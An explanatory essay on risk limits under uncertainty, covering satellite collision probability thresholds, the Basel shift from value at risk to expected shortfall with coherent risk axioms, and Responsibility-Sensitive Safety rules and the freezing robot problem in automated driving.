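The common threshold of 1 in 10,000 catches far fewer direct hits than an operator might expect. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman applied a more general version of the formula to three missions' records from 2021 to 2024. On average, the threshold would have caught 71% of direct hits for the Terra satellite, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi space telescope. These figures cover only objects that the tracking networks can detect.

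The false confidence theorem extends the problem beyond satellites. Suppose someone estimates an unknown quantity from data and expresses the result as a smooth probability distribution of bounded height. For any confidence level short of 100%, there is a false statement that will almost always receive at least that much confidence. The proof relies on a region around the true value so small that the distribution almost always gives it less than, say, 1%. The false statement that the true value lies outside the region then receives more than 99%. When satellite tracking errors are large, the disc of positions that mean a collision is such a region.

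Balch and colleagues attribute this to a basic rule of probability, which requires that any belief not assigned to "collision" be assigned to "no collision". Someone with poor data may have little reason to believe either.

### Replies to the false-confidence argument

*The False Confidence Theorem and Bayesian Reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is no paradox here. It compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would rightly have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about two satellites should think a collision unlikely, because collisions are rare for any given pair.

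Both sides can be right, because they are counting different things. Suppose a million poorly tracked encounters each have a collision probability of 2 in a million. On average, two end in a collision. The common threshold permits staying on course every time, so it prevents neither collision, even though every probability was correct. Preventing both would require a manoeuvre in every one of the million encounters.

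This defence only works if computed probabilities match how often collisions happen, and Morris and colleagues doubt that they do. The standard calculation implicitly assumes that, before any tracking, every miss distance and direction in the plane is equally likely. Having no reason to favour one position over another may justify that assumption as a starting belief, but it does not show that all positions occur equally often. When Morris and colleagues tried to estimate how often different positions occur from the Hubble telescope's encounters, the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own implementation.

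Hejduk and colleagues accept that a low collision probability calculated from poor data does not prove safety, but they would still stay on course. A manoeuvre interrupts scientific work and can go wrong, for instance if a thruster sticks. They also argue that an object with a very uncertain path is much like one that nobody has found, and that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which makes up most of the objects that could destroy a satellite. DLR counts about 40,000 catalogued objects, against more than a million pieces of debris larger than 1 centimetre.

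The consistency argument is weaker than the argument from cost. Operators accept the risk from untracked debris because they cannot avoid it. That does not justify accepting a risk they can avoid. But if the data are poor, avoiding the risk may take a large manoeuvre, and operators will find it harder to know whether the new path is safer.

### What more cautious rules would cost

One remedy replaces the computed probability with the highest value it could have for any error s. Writing u for d²/2s² turns the formula into P = (R²/d²) × u × exp(−u), which is largest at u = 1. The worst error is therefore s = d/√2, and the maximum probability is

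P_max = R² / (e × d²)

where e is about 2.718. In the example this is 1.5 in 10,000, so an operator with an error of 10 kilometres would have to manoeuvre. Salvatore Alfano, who proposed the method, meant it for encounters whose error is larger than d/√2, where more tracking could raise the probability. Applied to every encounter, it would also force a manoeuvre at an error of 200 metres, where good data show that the objects will miss.

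For poorly tracked objects, where probability is least informative, this amounts to the older method of setting a minimum miss distance. With R = 20 metres and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the satellite must manoeuvre if d is below about 1.2 kilometres, however large the error. P_max is not a true worst case, because it keeps the predicted miss distance fixed, and Hejduk and colleagues note that new tracking data usually change that distance.

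Balch and colleagues propose a stricter remedy. The operator draws a region around each satellite's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with high confidence, and manoeuvres if the regions overlap. If the error estimates are right, regions extending four standard deviations limit the chance of missing a real collision to about 0.23%, whatever the tracking quality. The operator can also wait for more data, which shrinks the regions.

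Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, measured how many encounters such rules would flag. They used NASA's records for 28 satellites from October 2018 to December 2023 and set the decision at one day before closest approach. Their version of the overlap rule used a combined region of three standard deviations.

| Rule | Flagged per satellite per year, 600–800 km altitude | Flagged per satellite per year, 350–500 km altitude |
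|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.14 | 7.83 |
| The same, plus maximum probability where diluted | 2.27 | 11.37 |
| Overlapping regions | 78 | 247 |

Using maximum probability doubles the number of encounters that exceed the limit at higher altitudes and raises it by 45% at lower ones. In 2019, Hejduk and colleagues rejected a similar increase as unsustainable because they expected a new radar to multiply the number of tracked objects. Five years later, Hejduk and Snow thought that operators could probably handle the increase. A limit on probability does not account for how many fragments a collision would produce. Hejduk and Snow found that 70% of the added encounters at higher altitudes and 87% at lower ones could produce at least 100 sizeable fragments in a collision.

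Another option is a statistical test that assumes a collision and permits staying on course only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. Morris and colleagues report a preliminary NASA estimate that a test missing 1 in 10,000 direct hits would require about eight times as many manoeuvres as the common threshold. In the data of Elkantassi and colleagues, a similar test flagged 11,576 encounters, about 37 times the 315 flagged by the common threshold. A looser version that accepts missing about one collision in ten still flagged 5,246.

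Hejduk and Snow think the overlap rule demands more than most operators at the higher altitudes could or would accept. Yet it requires 78 manoeuvres a year, only about twice as many as each Starlink satellite already makes. SpaceX has automated the decision, while many other organisations keep analysts on call. NASA's science missions can also lose data each time a satellite leaves its normal orbit.

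## Bank trading risk: from a quantile to the average of the worst losses

Satellite operators limit the probability of one kind of event, a collision, while banks have long applied a probability limit to trading losses, which can be of any size. A bank must hold enough capital, meaning its shareholders' money, to absorb losses before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks need, and national authorities turn them into law.

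The older standard dates from 1996 and was essentially still in effect in 2013, according to Models and Risk's *An evaluation of the Basel III market risk proposals* (2013). A bank with an approved model estimated the 99% quantile of its loss over ten days, its value at risk or VaR. The basic test was

multiplier × VaR ≤ capital

Suppose the multiplier is 3 and a bank has $300 million of capital for its trading. Its VaR can be at most $100 million. The bank may add a trade if the VaR of its whole portfolio, including that trade, stays within this limit. A trade that gains when the bank's other positions lose can lower the VaR and make room for other trades. The bank can also increase the limit by raising more capital, so the rule limits its positions relative to its capital.

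### Losses beyond the quantile

In trading, a loss can be negative, which means a gain. Suppose a bank sells insurance against a market crash that has a 0.9% probability of happening in the next ten days. Each contract earns 10 and pays out 1,000 if the crash comes. On each contract, the bank gains 10 with probability 99.1% and loses 990 with probability 0.9%, for an average gain of 1.

The 99% quantile of the contract's loss is −10, a gain, because the probability of a crash is below 1%. If the bank has no other positions, the quantile rule therefore lets it sell any number of these contracts on the same crash without holding any capital. The tail average at the 97.5% level is (0.009 × 990 − 0.016 × 10) / 0.025 = 350 per contract, so a rule based on the tail average limits how many the bank can sell with the capital it has.

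The same fault explains why, in Majumdar and Pavone's robotics example, a controller with a 20% chance of costing ten billion has the better quantile. Averaged over the worst 30% of outcomes, that controller costs about 6.7 billion, against 2.7 billion for the other.

Banks had far too little capital for their trading positions before the financial crisis of 2007–08, according to *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary by the BIS, which hosts the Basel Committee. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the banking term for the tail average. The Committee (2016) adopted the change in January 2016 to capture "tail risk" and keep capital adequate in periods of market stress.

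### From 99% to 97.5%

The new standard also lowered the level from 99% to 97.5%. For normally distributed losses with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s, the two measures nearly coincide:

99% quantile = 2.326 × s

97.5% tail average = (0.0584 / 0.025) × s = 2.338 × s

Here 0.0584 is the height of the standard normal curve at its 97.5% quantile. The tail average is 0.5% higher, so the change of measure would barely affect a bank with normally distributed losses. The gap widens when extreme losses are more common. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of heavy tails, the tail average is 11% higher.

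But the new measure isn't higher for every position. If a position loses 100 with probability 1.2% and otherwise nothing, its 99% quantile is 100 and its 97.5% tail average is 48.

The Basel Committee's current text, *Internal models approach*, also requires banks to calibrate the tail average to the most severe twelve months for their current portfolio in a period going back at least to 2007. Banks must also allow more time for positions that are harder to sell. The old rule set ten days for everything, while the new one sets ten days for the share prices of large companies and 60 for the credit spreads of risky corporate bonds. Because the rule scales losses by the square root of time, a position that depends entirely on 60-day factors counts as √6, or about 2.4, times its ten-day tail average.

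The rule recognizes only half the reduction in risk that banks calculate with their models when they spread risk across types of market. Suppose the tail average is 100 for share prices alone, 100 for interest rates alone, and 140 for both together. The rule uses 170, the midpoint between 140 and 200, the sum of the two separate figures.

Some risks have too few real prices for the bank to model them. For these, the bank must propose a stress scenario at least as prudent as the tail average. If its supervisor accepts no scenario, the bank must use the largest possible loss, which makes the rule a worst-case limit.

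Using banks' data from 2015, the Basel Committee estimated that the package would raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% at the median bank and by 40% on a weighted average. These figures predate a 2019 revision of the standard. They also cover all the changes together, so they do not show how much of the increase comes from replacing the quantile.

### How a quantile can reward concentration

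A quantile can also be low for each of two positions and high for the two together. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100. The 95% quantile of the loss on each loan is 0. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, so the quantile for the pair is 100.

The tail average of each loan is 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80. For the pair, both loans fail with probability 0.16%, and one failure fills the remaining 4.84% of the worst 5%:

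(0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2

This is well below 80 + 80 = 160, because the loans are unlikely to fail together. The table compares three ways to lend 200 to independent borrowers, each of whom fails with probability 0.04.

| Lending | 95% quantile | 95% tail average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to one borrower | 0 | 160 |
| 100 to each of two | 100 | 103.2 |
| 2 to each of a hundred | 14 | 17.1 |

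The quantile is lowest for the single large loan, although most lenders would consider it the riskiest of the three. The tail average falls as the bank spreads its lending.

A tail-average rule can still pass two positions separately and fail them together. With a limit of 100, each loan of 100 passes with a tail average of 80, but the pair fails with a tail average of 103.2. The tail average for the pair is never higher than the sum of the separate tail averages, however. A bank can therefore divide its limit among its trading desks, and if every desk stays within its share, the whole bank stays within the limit. With a quantile, every desk could report 0 while the bank as a whole is far over its limit. Absolute prohibitions in ethics raise a similar problem when each of two acts is permissible but doing both is not.

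The Basel standard still measures the risk that borrowers default with a quantile, set at 99.9% over one year. Suppose two independent bonds each have a 0.06% probability of default in that year. Each bond's loss quantile is 0, but the probability that at least one defaults is 0.12%, so the pair's quantile is the loss on one bond, which is more than the sum of the separate quantiles. This fault will rarely be so obvious in large portfolios.

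### Four axioms for a coherent measure

In *Coherent measures of risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms that a measure of financial risk should satisfy, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. Here ρ(X) is the measure of a harm X, and each axiom puts a condition on a permission rule that compares ρ(X) with a limit.

Monotonicity requires that if X is at most Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y). A rule that permits an action must therefore permit any action that does no more harm in every outcome. Majumdar and Pavone show that a formula popular in robotics, the average plus the variance, violates this axiom. Suppose one controller does harm of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another does harm of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. The first is never worse, but it scores 3.75 against 3.44 because its harm varies more, so a limit of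 3.5 would permit only the second.

Translation invariance requires that adding a guaranteed harm of c raise the measure by exactly c, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. A guaranteed loss of 5 then uses up 5 units of the limit. This property also lets a bank read the measure as an amount of money, because setting aside ρ(X) to cover losses reduces the measure of the remaining loss to zero.

Positive homogeneity requires that if every harm is multiplied by the same positive factor, the measure is multiplied by that factor too. A bank whose position uses half the limit can therefore double the position, but no more. Converting both the losses and the limit from dollars to euros also leaves every decision unchanged. The axiom is more doubtful for very large positions, because selling a huge holding pushes down the price, so a bank may lose more than ten times as much on a position ten times the size.

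When risk is measured by a quantile, the two loans violate subadditivity, the condition that ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). This condition allows a bank to divide its limit among its desks. It applies only where harms add. If two actions together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone, their joint harm isn't X + Y and the condition gives no guarantee.

The quantile satisfies the first three axioms but fails the fourth. The average, the tail average and the worst case satisfy all four. The axioms are therefore a reason to reject the quantile, but they don't determine how cautious the measure should be.

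### A worst-case average over reweighted probabilities

Coherent measures all have the same mathematical form. If there are finitely many outcomes, any measure that satisfies the four axioms equals

ρ(X) = the largest average of X under any distribution in a fixed set S

Each distribution in S assigns its own probabilities to the same outcomes. A limit on a coherent measure therefore caps the action's average loss under every distribution in S, including the one that makes that average highest.

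For the ordinary average, S contains only the estimated distribution. For the worst case, it contains every possible distribution, including the one that makes the worst outcome certain. For the 95% tail average, it contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 1/0.05 = 20 times as likely as in the estimated distribution.

In the two-loan example, the estimated probability that both loans fail is 0.0016. The worst distribution multiplies this by 20, giving 0.032, and puts the remaining 0.968 on a single failure. This is allowed because 20 times the estimated probability of a single failure is more than 1. The average loss is then 0.032 × 200 + 0.968 × 100 = 103.2, which equals the earlier tail average.

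A limit on the 95% tail average therefore also protects against some mistakes in the probabilities. It keeps the overall average loss within the limit even if bad outcomes are up to 20 times as likely as estimated, or up to 40 times at the 97.5% level in the Basel standard. It does not protect against outcomes that the model treats as impossible, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

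The formula also shows why these measures are subadditive. Under the distribution in S that is worst for X + Y, ρ(X + Y) is the average of X plus the average of Y. Those averages are at most ρ(X) and ρ(Y), the largest that X and Y reach over S, so ρ(X + Y) is at most ρ(X) + ρ(Y). The harder half of the theorem is that every measure satisfying the axioms has such a set.

### The case for using the axioms in robotics

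Majumdar and Pavone want robots to assess risk by the same standards, and they point to the Basel change as evidence of how much the axioms have influenced finance. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money to cover possible damage. The size of the deposit is the risk measure. An agency that is neutral about risk would set the deposit at the average cost, and an extremely cautious one would set it at the worst possible cost.

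On this reading, monotonicity means that if one robot always does at least as much damage as another, it needs at least as large a deposit. Subadditivity means that two robots together need a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the other's failure.

They add two axioms. The first requires that the measures of harms that always rise and fall together add up, with no discount for diversification. For example, two loans of 100 to the same borrower, each with a tail average of 80, have a combined tail average of 160. Under the second, two actions with the same distribution of costs must have the same measure, whichever events cause those costs. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of tail averages at different levels, which range from the ordinary average to the worst case.

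Majumdar and Pavone are less sure that the axioms about combining harms suit every robot. A humanoid robot might have one cost for leaning too far and another for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what adding the two separate risks would mean. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that such low-level control may need different axioms. They also warn that risk assessments made at successive steps can conflict, which matters for AI agents that act many times.

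The starting assumption that all costs are in money also limits the argument, because a deposit can pay for a broken robot but cannot undo a death. The axioms can still apply to a count of deaths, but the interpretation as a deposit is then much less convincing.

### Checking a forecast against results

The best argument for the quantile is that it is easier to estimate and check. Suppose a bank lost 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 60 on its six worst days of the year, roughly the worst 2.5%. The average of these losses is 20. If the largest loss had been 120, the average would have been 30, but the estimated quantile would not have changed.

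Supervisors check a bank's model by backtesting, which compares past forecasts with the losses that followed. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* still uses one-day VaR at 99%, even though capital now depends on the tail average. The Basel Committee explained in an earlier version of the standard that the period is one day because large banks change their positions too much over ten days for a meaningful comparison.

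A day whose loss exceeds the forecast is called an exception, and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Too many exceptions raise the multiplier on the tail average. The probabilities in the table assume that exceptions on different days are independent.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Probability if the true rate is 2% |
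|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | below 0.1% | 3% |

If a bank's multiplier is 2 instead of 1.5, the same capital supports a tail average only three-quarters as large. But the test is weak, because a model whose forecasts fail at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of avoiding any penalty. The test also doesn't measure how far a loss exceeds the forecast, so a bank can pass even if its estimate of the tail average, which determines its capital, is badly wrong.

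Statisticians have a more formal version of the argument for the quantile. A measure is elicitable if forecasts can be scored so that only the measure's true value minimizes the expected penalty. The average is elicitable because squared error has this property. The 95% quantile is also elicitable, using a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty by 0.95 per unit when the loss is above the forecast and increases it by 0.05 per unit when the loss is below. For a smooth distribution, the expected reduction and increase are equal when the loss has exactly a 5% chance of exceeding the forecast, which is the definition of the 95% quantile.

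No such score exists for the tail average. Suppose one action does 8 units of harm for certain, and another does 400 units with probability 0.001 and otherwise none. Both have a 95% tail average of 8. If such a score existed, a forecast of 8 would have the lowest expected penalty for each action. The same forecast would also be best for a coin toss between them, because any forecast's expected penalty for the coin toss is the average of its expected penalties for the two actions. But the tail average of the coin toss is (0.0005 × 400 + 0.0495 × 8) / 0.05 = 11.92.

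This makes competing forecasts of the tail average harder to rank, but they can still be tested. A supervisor can first check the quantile Q and then compare the forecast tail average with the average of Q + max(0, X − Q) / 0.05 over past days. If Q is right, the expected value of that quantity is the tail average. The tail average's lack of elicitability therefore can't alone justify backtesting only the quantile. Better reasons are probably that exceptions are simple to count and extreme losses are scarce.

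Even a quantile is hard to check at a high enough level. The Basel Committee acknowledges that standard backtesting cannot robustly validate its measure of default risk, the 99.9% quantile over one year. If a model were accurate, losses would exceed that quantile in one year out of a thousand on average. Banks therefore have to rely more on stress tests and other indirect checks.

### Adoption by the end of 2026

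More than ten years after the Committee adopted the tail average, many large banks still do not use it to set their capital. The original starting date was January 2019. The European Union has postponed the new market-risk rules twice, most recently to 1 January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* (June 2026), a temporary multiplier would offset the increase for banks whose capital requirements rise under the new rules, unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. AFME (2026), a trade association that supports the measure, says the multiplier cancels any increase until the end of 2029.

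The Commission's reason was competition, since it expected other major jurisdictions to start at least a year later. US regulators replaced their 2023 proposal with a new one in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve had scheduled a vote on final rules for 10 December.

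A bank subject to the new rules, usually called FRTB (Fundamental Review of the Trading Book), can still avoid the tail average by using the standardised approach, which calculates capital from regulators' formulas. UBS and the Bank of Montreal have both chosen this approach, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). Regulators are considering changes that would make internal models more attractive, but risk managers expect only a small increase in their use, as *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in November.

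## Automated driving: safe distance under reasonable worst-case assumptions

Fatal crashes are too rare for a developer of self-driving cars to test a probability limit the way banks can, using the gain or loss they record every trading day. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the probability of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving and assume that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and every change to the driving software would require a new test. Even in a test that long, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of causing none.

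A literal worst-case limit would not work either, because a car could meet it only by staying parked. On a motorway, a car often has others in front, behind and on both sides, and nothing it does can rule out one of them swerving into it.

The three researchers, who work at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a rule that guards only against the worst that other road users might reasonably do. They based it on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car that follows RSS can still be in a crash, but its driving decisions will not cause one as long as the assumptions hold.

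### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another along a straight lane, and the front car brakes at the highest rate assumed in the rule. The rear car takes time to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates during that time. It then brakes at the lowest rate the rule allows.

Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, t the response time and a the rear car's acceleration. Let b be the gentle braking rate and B the hard one. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r × t + ½at² and reaches a speed of v_r + at. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. For the rear car to stop behind the front car, the distance between them at the start must be at least

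d = v_r × t + ½at² + (v_r + at)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative. Comparing the stopping positions is enough when b is smaller than B. Once the two cars are moving at the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the distance shrinks until both have stopped. It is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 3 m/s², gentle braking of 4 m/s² and hard braking of 8 m/s². The minimum distance is

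30 + 1.5 + 33²/8 − 30²/16 = 111 metres

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², the distance falls to 66 metres. The table shows how the two braking rates affect this distance. The last column gives the most cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum distance.

| Rear car's braking (m/s²) | Front car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum distance | Cars per hour |
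|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 66 m | 1,520 |
| 4 | 8 | 111 m | 930 |
| 4 | 10 | 123 m | 850 |
| 4 | 12 | 130 m | 800 |
| 4 | unlimited | 168 m | 630 |

The rates of 4 and 8 m/s² are a rule of thumb from German driving schools, according to Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a software library that implements RSS. Drivers in Germany commonly keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which would be 54 metres here. RSS requires 111 metres, about twice that, partly because it assumes that the rear car might be accelerating. Without that assumption, it would require 86 metres.

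A car can't always keep the minimum distance, because another car may cut in ahead of it, so RSS also prescribes a response. When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time. It must then brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also has a proof for driving along a lane, carried out with theorem-proving software.

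The formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes, as *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out. Suppose the rear car brakes at 10 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged. The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the rear car gains 7.6 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed, so it would crash if it started any closer than that. The paper adds a second formula for such cases.

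### How the bounds bring probability back in

Choosing the bounds for RSS requires a judgement about what is likely, although RSS uses no probabilities after that. Intel says modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², so a limit of 8 m/s² leaves out some physically possible stops. If a regulator sets the limit at a rate that only one emergency stop in a thousand exceeds, the rule guards against the other 999, which makes it a limit on the 99.9% quantile of braking. A guardrail that takes the worst case over plausible theories likewise depends on which theories count as plausible.

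Suppose the rear car keeps its 111 metres and the front car brakes at 12 m/s² instead of 8. If the rear car accelerates for a full second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at 44 km/h. If it brakes at 8 m/s² after that second, it stops with 49 metres to spare. Because RSS combines several pessimistic assumptions, a crash usually requires more than one thing to go wrong.

The engineering association IEEE (2022) calls behaviour reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Its standard 2846 lists the quantities that developers must bound in each traffic situation, such as the braking of a car ahead or the speed of a pedestrian. The standard does not set the values, but a later document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior*, gives guidance on choosing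 them. German regulation lets automated vehicles assume that the vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

Koopman and colleagues object that choosing worst-case assumptions that are only probably true "simply buries the problem". They calculated that the minimum following distance for two cars at 25 m/s ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent braking and the front car has poor braking, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. People would not accept a car that always kept the larger distance.

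Their solution divides driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as a dry level road or an icy hill. Engineers prove what is safe in the worst case within each category, and the car estimates which category it is in, so the remaining uncertainty is whether that estimate is right. They apply the same idea to children who might run out from behind parked cars, because assuming a child behind every parked car would cause permanent gridlock. A car could instead drive faster in the middle of the night and slow almost to a stop after a ball rolls into the street.

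*SafeCast* (2025) estimates the acceleration and braking limits from how nearby vehicles have been driving. This makes RSS less conservative, but a driver's past behaviour may be a poor predictor of how hard that driver would brake in an emergency.

Regulators have also used bounded assumptions to decide which crashes an automated car must avoid. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes one such test in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated driving on motorways. The test assumes that the car needs 0.35 seconds to respond and can then brake at 6 m/s². When a car travelling 50 km/h slower cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the gap between them is more than about 21 metres and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

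The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles rely less on such tests. A UN forum adopted them in June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must make a safety case, a documented argument that their system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (the law firm Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers will probably have more freedom to choose their own bounds, and will have to defend that choice.

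### Effects on crashes and traffic

The evidence that RSS prevents crashes comes mostly from simulations. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, took 6,146 episodes of one car following another from recordings of drivers in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. They simulated these episodes with automated controllers that followed RSS. The rule made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe.

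They also tested a less conservative version, which replaces the maximum acceleration in the formula with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier. It kept shorter distances and allowed higher average speeds than the original. For most near-crashes, it also raised the average minimum time to collision, which is the distance divided by the closing speed. With one controller, this average was 4.08 seconds, compared with 1.65 seconds for the human driver. The comparison somewhat favours the automated controllers, because the researchers chose events in which the human drivers had nearly crashed.

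Braking early can also cause a crash. Mattas and colleagues simulated cars cutting in at different speeds and distances, and compared RSS with the UN's models and a model of their own. RSS prevented some crashes that the UN models did not, because it made the car brake before the situation became an emergency. But it also led to crashes in some cases where every other model avoided one. In these cases, a car a short distance ahead was drifting slowly towards the automated car's lane, and the automated car was travelling much faster. The automated car would have passed before the other car arrived if it had kept its speed, but RSS made it brake, and the two collided.

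At 0.1 m/s, the slowest sideways speed in the simulations, the other car would take 16 seconds to cross the 1.6 metres between it and the automated car. If the automated car starts 10 metres behind and is travelling 50 km/h faster, it would pass the other car in about 1.5 seconds.

Mattas and colleagues propose a model that first checks whether the two paths would meet, then brakes harder when the danger is greater. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this model as its main standard for deciding whether the tested car was responsible for a crash, with RSS as an additional check. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS's caution as desirable on the road but unhelpful for finding difficult test cases that a car could still handle, so it replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on physical limits.

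Mobileye has proposed using RSS to assist human drivers too. Existing emergency systems brake hard, typically when a collision is one or two seconds away at current speeds. If a car at 36 km/h follows another that is only slightly slower, such a system may classify a gap of 3 centimetres as safe. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) suggest braking earlier and more gently. False alarms would then be less dangerous, so engineers could make the system more sensitive and it would miss fewer real dangers. They cite a finding that cars with existing warning and braking systems have 64% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. They estimate that their own system would prevent about 99% of rear-end crashes, assuming it fails in less than 1% of dangerous situations. They did not test it on the road.

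Cautious driving rules do not always slow traffic. UN Regulation 157 allows an automated car to change lanes only if it leaves enough room for the car behind it in the new lane. If the automated car travels at 25 m/s and the car behind at 30 m/s, the required distance is 31 metres. *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2024) found that 43% of 7,832 lane changes by human drivers on German motorways would have broken this rule.

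They then simulated a congested stretch of motorway with 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of cars obeying the rule, and ran each case 30 times. Average speed rose even when only 20% of cars obeyed it, and the number of lane changes stayed about the same. Abrupt lane changes force the cars behind to brake, which can set off waves of slow traffic. The simulation tested only the lane-change rule, so it does not show what would happen if every car also kept RSS's long following distances.

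### The freezing robot problem

RSS always leaves the car at least one permitted action. Each nearby car can only lower the maximum acceleration the rule allows, so the lowest of these limits satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a small change to the rule could destroy this property. If the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to speed up and brake at the same time, which would leave it no permitted action.

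Robots that move through crowds can run into the same difficulty, which *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls the freezing robot problem. Once the robot's surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, its planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Suppose a robot will pass a pedestrian in two seconds, and the pedestrian is in the middle of a corridor 6 metres wide. One laboratory study that IEEE lists measured walking speeds of up to 1.8 m/s. At that speed, the pedestrian could move 3.6 metres before the robot passes, enough to reach either wall. If the robot has to guard against every possible movement, it must treat the whole corridor as blocked.

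Better predictions would help here, but Trautman and Krause argue that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. If people walk towards a robot in a row with half-metre gaps between them, a robot 60 centimetres wide can't get through, even if it knows exactly where everyone intends to walk. A person would keep going and expect someone to make room. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) lists both uncertainty and the failure to anticipate cooperation as causes. That seems right, since uncertainty alone blocks the corridor, but the row of people would stop the robot even without uncertainty.

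One remedy is to model cooperation. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015), by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, extends a method that predicts the paths of the robot and the people around it together, taking into account that they avoid each other. The planner can then choose a path that is blocked now but that people are likely to clear. The paper reports 488 runs through dense crowds, made to study whether cooperation improves navigation. Relying on cooperation means giving up any guarantee for cases where people don't make room, for instance because they are looking at a phone.

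Drivers also depend on each other's cooperation. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car that changed lanes only when no one else had to adjust would block traffic, so RSS allows some lane changes that make other drivers adjust.

Another remedy is to accept a small probability of conflict. Suppose the pedestrian's sideways position after two seconds follows a normal distribution centred on the middle of the corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The pedestrian then has a 95% chance of being within 1.96 metres of the middle, which leaves about a metre free along each wall. A robot that keeps to one wall faces at most a 2.5% risk of conflict. But if it passes ten such pedestrians who move independently, the risk of at least one conflict can reach 22%.

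*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a probability limit for self-parking cars. A safety program overrides a driving command if it estimates that the command's probability of avoiding a collision is too low. The program steps in less often than one that guards against every possibility, but it depends on how well its model predicts pedestrians. That model assumes normally distributed walking speeds, with different distributions for adults, children and elderly people.

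*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) combines the two approaches for robots and vehicles. Developers would try to prove that the remaining risk is acceptably low, without ruling out every failure. Where probabilities are hard to estimate, as with deliberate interference by people, they would assume the worst behaviour within limits based on laws or expert knowledge.

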